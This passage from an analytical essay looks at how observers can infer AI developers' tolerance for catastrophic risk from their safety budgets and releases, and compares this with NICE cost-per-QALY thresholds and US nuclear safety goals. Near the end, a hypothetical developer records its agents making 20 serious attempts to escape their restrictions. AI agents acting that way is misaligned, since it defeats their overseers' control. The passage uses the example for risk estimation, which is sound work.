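Gan's results also show why the last dollar of safety spending matters. The probability falls to 36% when customers give up 34.5% of services, and to 30% when they give up 69.1%. Suppose the services are worth $100 billion and the developer bears the cost. Refusing to give up the first 11.5% would imply that the developer values avoiding a catastrophe at no more than about $48 billion. Stopping at 34.5% instead of going on to 69.1% would imply a limit of about $580 billion. Both figures assume that the developer believes Gan's scenario.

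The compute for safety could also come from capability research, which would delay better models. At the 11.5% budget, Gan finds that it should come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64% of compute. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than paying customers. That share includes free users and internal use, so research could still be below 64%, but it gives some support for taking the compute from capability research.

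### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic provides one of the few specific figures on safety spending. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measures of AI development, including how the company allocates compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. For the AI-driven part of that work, the share was about 12%. Gan notes that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for that one week. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if companies coordinate on slowing down, so the share may reflect competitive pressure.

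The share allows a rough estimate of the safety budget. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If 6% of that went to safety work, Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety compute in six months, or 2% of revenue. The true figure could be quite different if the July week was unusual, and the estimate leaves out salaries.

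Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the final prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company seeking investors has a reason to play down such sacrifices, but it has the opposite incentive when it writes for a public worried about AI.

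Safety budgets leave out some of the costs of reducing risk, such as delays. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The lost time could cost more than a large research programme.

Six per cent of research compute is roughly 4% of Anthropic's total compute, well below the 14.8% in Gan's example. But Gan gets 14.8% by assuming that customers give up 11.5% of services, and doesn't calculate how much they should give up. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, want at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a broader category than safety alone.

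Jones's benchmark is for how much a society should spend, not a single company. One per cent of US GDP is almost $300 billion a year, about 16 times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its first-half rate. Jones also expects developers to spend too little without intervention, because much of the harm they risk would fall on others. If Jones's main assumptions are right, society almost certainly spends too little on AI safety, but that is only weak evidence about any one company's risk tolerance.

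Counting publications avoids relying on companies' own descriptions of their work. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares the volume of safety publications across companies. However, a company has more commercial reason to keep capability research secret than safety research, so its publications may overstate safety's share of its work.

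### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had in 2023, not of what it would own later. If its compute doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later. The promise was therefore poor evidence of how much OpenAI would give up in future. If OpenAI turned down a request for compute, that would be better evidence, provided an observer also knew how much its managers thought the proposed work would reduce the risk.

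### Problems with measuring safety spending

Companies and journalists don't agree on what counts as safety work. Mint describes Anthropic's 6% and 12% as compute for "safety work", while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes them as compute for "safety monitoring". The difference could be large, because Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026. If the compute used to run those monitors counts, the safety share could rise as the company uses more agents, even if it does no more safety research.

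Much safety work also improves the product. Suppose the $500 million programme would make a model more honest, and so worth $450 million more to customers. Its net cost is then $50 million, so declining it implies a weight of at most $100 billion instead of $1 trillion. Safety work can also speed up capability research. In Gan's model, a regulator that doesn't know whether this happens may choose a rule that leaves the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Where safety compute doesn't advance capability, not knowing how well safety research works raises that probability by at most 0.15 points at the same service budget.

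The price of compute can instead understate a programme's cost. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, and it earned almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If the $500 million programme used compute that would otherwise have earned revenue at that rate, it would cost about $3.4 billion in lost sales. Declining it would then imply a weight of up to $6.8 trillion. The lost sales could be smaller, since the next customer may pay less than the average one, but the accounting cost is probably still too low.

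The effect of the spending is harder still to measure. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic calls the returns on its safety investments unclear. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes new measures to track this. An observer could learn more from those measures than from a budget, but would still have to estimate how much safety progress lowers the probability of catastrophe.

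Safety research may be limited by a shortage of researchers and ideas rather than money. Anthropic's safety teams and model developers compete for the same skilled researchers, and a company can't fund a promising programme that nobody has thought of. If a company has already funded every good proposal it received, it may care a great deal about safety despite its small safety budget.

### Why a company might spend little

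Each of these invented companies would release a model worth $10 billion and decline the $500 million programme:

| | High tolerance | Low believed risk | Low believed effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the catastrophe | $200 billion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Believed probability of catastrophe | 1% | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| Share of the risk the programme would remove | 5% | 50% | 2% |
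| Value of the programme to the company | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Break-even probability for the release | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The high-tolerance company would accept almost 50 times as much risk as the others, but its budget looks the same.

Anthropic's statements fit more than one of these explanations. It rates its misalignment risk as "low", which could justify a small budget, and it also says it doesn't know how well safety spending works. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk assessors. If the evaluators recorded the safety proposals Anthropic turned down, with the cost of each and the risk reduction managers expected from it, an observer could start to estimate upper limits on the weight Anthropic gives to a catastrophe.

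## Inferred thresholds checked against stated ones

An observer who infers an AI developer's risk tolerance from its releases or budgets has no published figure to check the answer against. But some public bodies have both announced a risk limit and made enough decisions for analysts to infer one independently. Comparing the two gives some idea of how accurate such inference is when the data are good.

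### NICE's range and its decisions

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments to recommend to the National Health Service in England. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A treatment that costs £50,000 more than the existing one and adds two QALYs costs £25,000 per QALY. For most of its history, NICE's stated range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. It would normally approve an effective treatment below £20,000. The further the cost rose above £30,000, the stronger the additional reason it wanted, such as extending the life of someone close to death. The range is a price for health rather than a probability of harm, but analysts can infer it in much the same way as the EPA's price for avoiding a cancer case.

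Devlin and Parkin (2003), in *Does NICE have a cost effectiveness threshold*, collected the 51 yes-or-no decisions that NICE had made by May 2002 and could use 33 of them, including seven rejections. No cost cut-off separated the approvals from the rejections, because NICE had approved five of the nine treatments that cost more than £30,000 per QALY and rejected one that cost only £1,100. They therefore fitted a binary choice model and defined the threshold as the cost per QALY at which NICE was equally likely to approve or reject a treatment. The threshold was about £57,000 when cost was the only explanatory variable, and between £35,000 and £40,000 when they added the uncertainty of the cost estimate, the number of people with the disease and whether other treatments existed.

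A decade later, *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions* (Dakin, Devlin and colleagues, 2013) covered 763 decisions, about 430 of which suited the same kind of model. It put the threshold between £39,000 and £44,000 per QALY, depending on which other factors were included. In one version of the model, each extra £1,000 per QALY lowered the odds of approval by 6.9%. The odds were even at about £43,400 per QALY and about 2 to 1 in favour at £33,400. Cost per QALY alone predicted 82% of the decisions correctly, compared with about two-thirds for always guessing "approve".

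The inferred threshold of roughly £40,000 is a third higher than the top of the stated range. It is tempting to conclude that NICE was more generous than it admitted, but it could have followed its policy exactly. Suppose it approved everything up to £30,000, and everything up to £50,000 that had a strong additional reason, as half of the treatments did. It would then approve half of the treatments between £30,000 and £50,000, and an analyst who couldn't see the reasons would estimate a threshold of about £40,000. Dakin and colleagues acknowledge that missing factors would bias their estimate upwards. In both studies, the estimate fell as the researchers added explanations. (A group of drug companies, which would benefit if NICE paid more, funded the later study.)

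In both studies, it was also hard to tell what NICE believed a treatment would cost. Dakin and colleagues found two or more relevant cost figures for 45% of the decisions that had any. For example, NICE approved riluzole, a drug for motor neurone disease. Its guidance gave a cost of £34,000 to £43,500 per QALY, the main estimate in the supporting appraisal was £58,000, and a later revision gave £16,500 to £20,000. Depending on which figure the committee believed, the approval implies a threshold of at least £58,000 or at least £16,500.

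NICE's inferred and stated thresholds differ by less than a factor of two. Inferences about AI developers can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, because analysts lack the published estimates and the many refusals that NICE provides.

The stated range seems to have influenced NICE's decisions even though NICE often exceeded it. NICE approved about 92% of treatments below £20,000, 82% of those within the range and 38% of those above it. If its committees had ignored the range and judged costs in real terms, their threshold in pounds should have risen with inflation. Dakin and colleagues found no significant change in the threshold between 2000 and 2011, and adjusting costs for inflation made their model's predictions worse.

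NICE now uses a cost-effectiveness threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000, which applies to new and ongoing appraisals but not to past rejections. The government decided on the increase. NICE announced it in December 2025, as the UK struck a trade deal with the United States, and had never formally raised the range before, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. An analyst who saw only the decisions might need years to notice the change, and still couldn't tell whether NICE or the government had decided on it.

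NICE says one aim of the new range is to support the life sciences industry, so the range may not reflect how much anyone values health. Neither figure shows what NICE ought to pay. Dakin and colleagues note that NICE often approved treatments at costs well above an estimate of the point at which the health service loses as much health elsewhere as it gains from the treatment.

### Safety goals for US reactors

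In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated US nuclear reactors, told Congress that safety depended on reducing the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum". It couldn't calculate that probability, so it required plants to cope with hypothetical accidents under pessimistic assumptions. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that regulators did not quantify the remaining risk they were implicitly accepting. They had no method for quantifying it until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Before then, an observer could not have inferred a numerical tolerance from the licences, because the regulators had no numerical estimate of the risk.

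Proposals for a stated limit multiplied during the 1970s. In 1976 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested to Congress that an accident as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the committee urged the NRC to consider quantitative goals, and in 1980 it proposed a trial set. The Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the nuclear industry, and the NRC's policy staff soon produced their own.

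Heitner (1982), an NRC official, sent a power company a status report that compared these goals with the risk the country had already accepted by licensing plants, as estimated in the Reactor Safety Study. The advisory committee's goals allowed about 3 times the estimated risk, the staff's 17 times and the industry's 30 times.

This is what one would expect if a licence gives only a lower bound on tolerance. Regulators had approved plants that seemed much safer than any of the three groups' proposed limits required. If the NRC had taken the estimated risk of existing plants as its limit, it would have been stricter than its own advisers recommended. But the comparison depends on the estimates in the Reactor Safety Study, which critics had attacked. If the true risk was ten times higher, it was about three times what the committee's goals allowed, though the plants still met the other two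 sets of goals.

The industry wanted stated goals partly to prevent what it considered unnecessary regulation. Under the Forum's proposal, the NRC would reduce any risk above the main goals regardless of cost. For a risk below them, the NRC could require an improvement only if it showed that the improvement would cost no more than $100 per man-rem avoided (a man-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed). The staff's proposal to the Commissioners used $1,000, which would have justified much more expensive improvements. A stated goal can therefore protect a company from further demands as well as limit the risk it imposes.

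The NRC's 1986 policy sets two general goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of "viable competing technologies" (NRC). The NRC uses numerical objectives to help judge whether plants meet these goals. It also uses the goals to decide whether to impose new requirements on existing plants.

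Past acceptance of risk still influenced the goals through comparisons with other technologies, chiefly coal. The advisory committee had cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. For the same amount of nuclear power, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The coal estimates alone couldn't determine these numbers. The committee chose to set its limit at the low end of the range, and then had to decide how far below that to set the goal.

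### What an announced limit does

An announced limit influences a decision before anyone makes it. A drug company whose treatment costs £60,000 per QALY knows it needs a lower price or an unusually good argument, and the NICE committee knows it will have to justify an approval. The committee doesn't have to justify exceeding a limit that an analyst has inferred from its past approvals.

Outsiders can also check an institution's conduct against an announced limit. By 1982, a study of the Big Rock Point reactor had found that the probability of a large-scale fuel melt exceeded the goal of 1 in 10,000 per year that all three groups had proposed. Under the Forum's plan, that result could lead to a full study of the plant's risk to the public. If an analyst had inferred the limit from the plants that the NRC had licensed, Big Rock Point's licence would have counted as evidence that the NRC tolerated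 its risk, so the plant could not have exceeded that limit.

Announced limits are also easier to compare than inferred ones. Koessler and colleagues report that the annual probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. There may be good reasons for this 100,000-fold difference, but anyone can see it and ask for them. When inferred tolerances for two AI companies differ that much, the analyst may have been wrong about what one of them believes.

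People exposed to a risk can object to an announced limit before it applies to them. The NRC held two workshops on its goals in 1981, with public interest groups and doctors as well as the industry, and planned to ask for public comments on a draft. According to NICE, the government consulted on giving itself the power to direct NICE on its range before the range rose. Officials can ignore the replies, so consultation doesn't amount to consent. But an analyst can infer a limit only from decisions already made, when it is too late for the people those decisions exposed to danger to object beforehand.

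Inference is better at exposing inconsistency. NICE's stated range was the same for every disease, but Dakin and colleagues' most accurate model gave a threshold of about £20,000 for respiratory disease, £46,000 for cancer and £56,000 for musculoskeletal disease. These figures don't prove that NICE treated respiratory patients unfairly, because the treatments may have differed in other ways it considered relevant. But the common range does give those patients a reason to demand an explanation.

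### Limits on risk for AI developers

Koessler and colleagues think that AI developers would gain several of these advantages by stating limits on risk. If a company expresses its limits in deaths or dollars, it can set them at the same level for hacking and for biological weapons, and divide its safety spending accordingly. Capability thresholds might permit far more risk in one area than in the other without anyone noticing. A limit also attaches consequences to a risk estimate, which a company could otherwise ignore. And if a regulator limits risk instead of specifying safeguards, which may soon be out of date, developers have a reason to look for cheaper and more effective safeguards.

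Their main argument against such limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. AI also has so many uses that somebody has to decide which harms count. The number of harm categories matters too. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single combined limit of 100 in a million. If a developer applied the same limit to each of ten kinds of catastrophe instead of one, it could accept up to ten times the total risk.

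Choosing a limit also requires contentious judgements, such as how much to value future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. This seems right, although a board may agree to a release even if its members would never agree on the value of a life.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that, for now, limits on risk should inform decisions without determining them. A company would mainly use its limit to help set capability thresholds. Suppose it will accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance that its model enables a mass-casualty attack, and expects 50 people a year to try. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. If safeguards stop 90% of attempts, each of the rest can have about a 1 in 5,000 chance. The company would set its capability threshold at the level where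 a user's chance of success reaches that limit. If it later learns that 500 people a year are trying, the permitted chance per attempt has to fall to a tenth of its earlier value. A company that had started from the capability threshold would have no clear reason to change it in response.

A company that exceeds the limit could also face direct consequences short of a ban, such as having to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outside evaluators.

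NICE's range is this kind of informative limit, and its record is fairly encouraging. Committees often exceeded the range, but not by much on average, and they rejected most treatments above it. An AI developer would be under more pressure to find a reason to exceed its limit, because it may gain billions of dollars by doing so, while NICE earns nothing from the drugs it approves.

### Caution for show

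Most AI companies have probably made their decisions so far without considering what risk tolerance an analyst would infer from them. They would start to consider it if regulators, insurers or investors began to use the inferred figures.

Suppose a regulator inspects a developer less often if its decisions imply a tolerance below a 0.1% chance of catastrophe for a $10 billion release, and that fewer inspections are worth $500 million to the company. The company announces a pause that costs $300 million, though it privately thinks the pause achieves nothing. The pause gives no bound on the company's tolerance, because it costs less than the company gains by looking cautious. But an observer who assumes that the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points would calculate that the company treats a catastrophe as a loss of at least $15 trillion, which implies a tolerance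 of at most about 0.07%. A cheap pause also gives no bound if it saves the company from a scandal.

As more people rely on the inferred figure, companies gain more by looking cautious, so the figure becomes less trustworthy. A company could also be strict about the public releases that observers count while taking larger risks with models it uses internally.

Stated limits have a similar problem, because a company can meet one by lowering its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies divide the work among several assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the extra risk when a pathogen is acquired and another the extra risk when it is released. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to push the total below the limit. Analysts who infer a limit from a company's decisions have no comparable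 way to check its motives.

Inferred thresholds can at least avoid relying on the institution's own account of its reasons. Devlin and Parkin did not ask NICE which evidence it had taken into account, because they wanted data free of explanations invented after the event. They later let NICE's staff inspect the data, but made only one change, in a case where they had broken their own rules. This made the results harder for NICE to influence, but the data sometimes included a figure that the committee had not relied on.

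### Records that would make inference sounder

A record that a developer makes before each decision could reduce both problems. The most useful items would be these:

| What the developer records | What an observer could do with it |
|---|---|
| The estimated probability of catastrophe if it releases the model, as a range | Separate what the company believed from how much weight it gave to the harm |
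| The same estimate if it doesn't release the model | Measure the risk that the release adds |
| Each option it rejected, with the expected cost and risk | Put limits on that weight from both sides |
| Every refusal, including models it never announced, and the reason | Find an upper limit on the company's tolerance |
| The highest risk at which it would still have approved the release | Compare the tolerance directly with a stated limit |
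| Who made the decision and who disagreed | Distinguish a change in tolerance from a change of staff |

The record should specify which estimate the decision-makers used. Devlin and Parkin had hundreds of pages of evidence about some treatments, but they often couldn't find the source of the cost figure in NICE's guidance, and some of the manufacturers' evidence was confidential. An AI company that published five risk estimates from five teams, without saying which one the board used, would leave observers with the same problem.

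NICE's committees decide on the maximum cost per QALY they would accept for a treatment. A developer could similarly state the highest risk it would have accepted, though it may object that nobody can put a number on that. When NICE prepared for the new range, it explained that it planned to add £5,000 to the maximum a committee had already decided on for a treatment still under appraisal. With a figure like that for every decision, an analyst could estimate the limit without waiting for hundreds of approvals and rejections. A probability of catastrophe is much harder to judge than the cost of a drug, so a company might reasonably give a range rather than a single figure.

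Publishing some of these records would reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse a model. The developer could instead give them to an outside evaluator before the decision and let the evaluator publish a summary a year later. The developer could not then adjust the estimates after seeing how the public reacted, although it could still write them with the evaluator in mind.

The evaluator could also test the company's estimates against events that happen often enough to be counted. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve risk estimates. Suppose a developer predicts that its agents will make two serious attempts to escape their restrictions in a year, and then records 20. The evaluator would have good reason to think that the developer had also underestimated rarer dangers, and that some of its apparently bold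 releases came from overconfidence rather than a high tolerance for risk.
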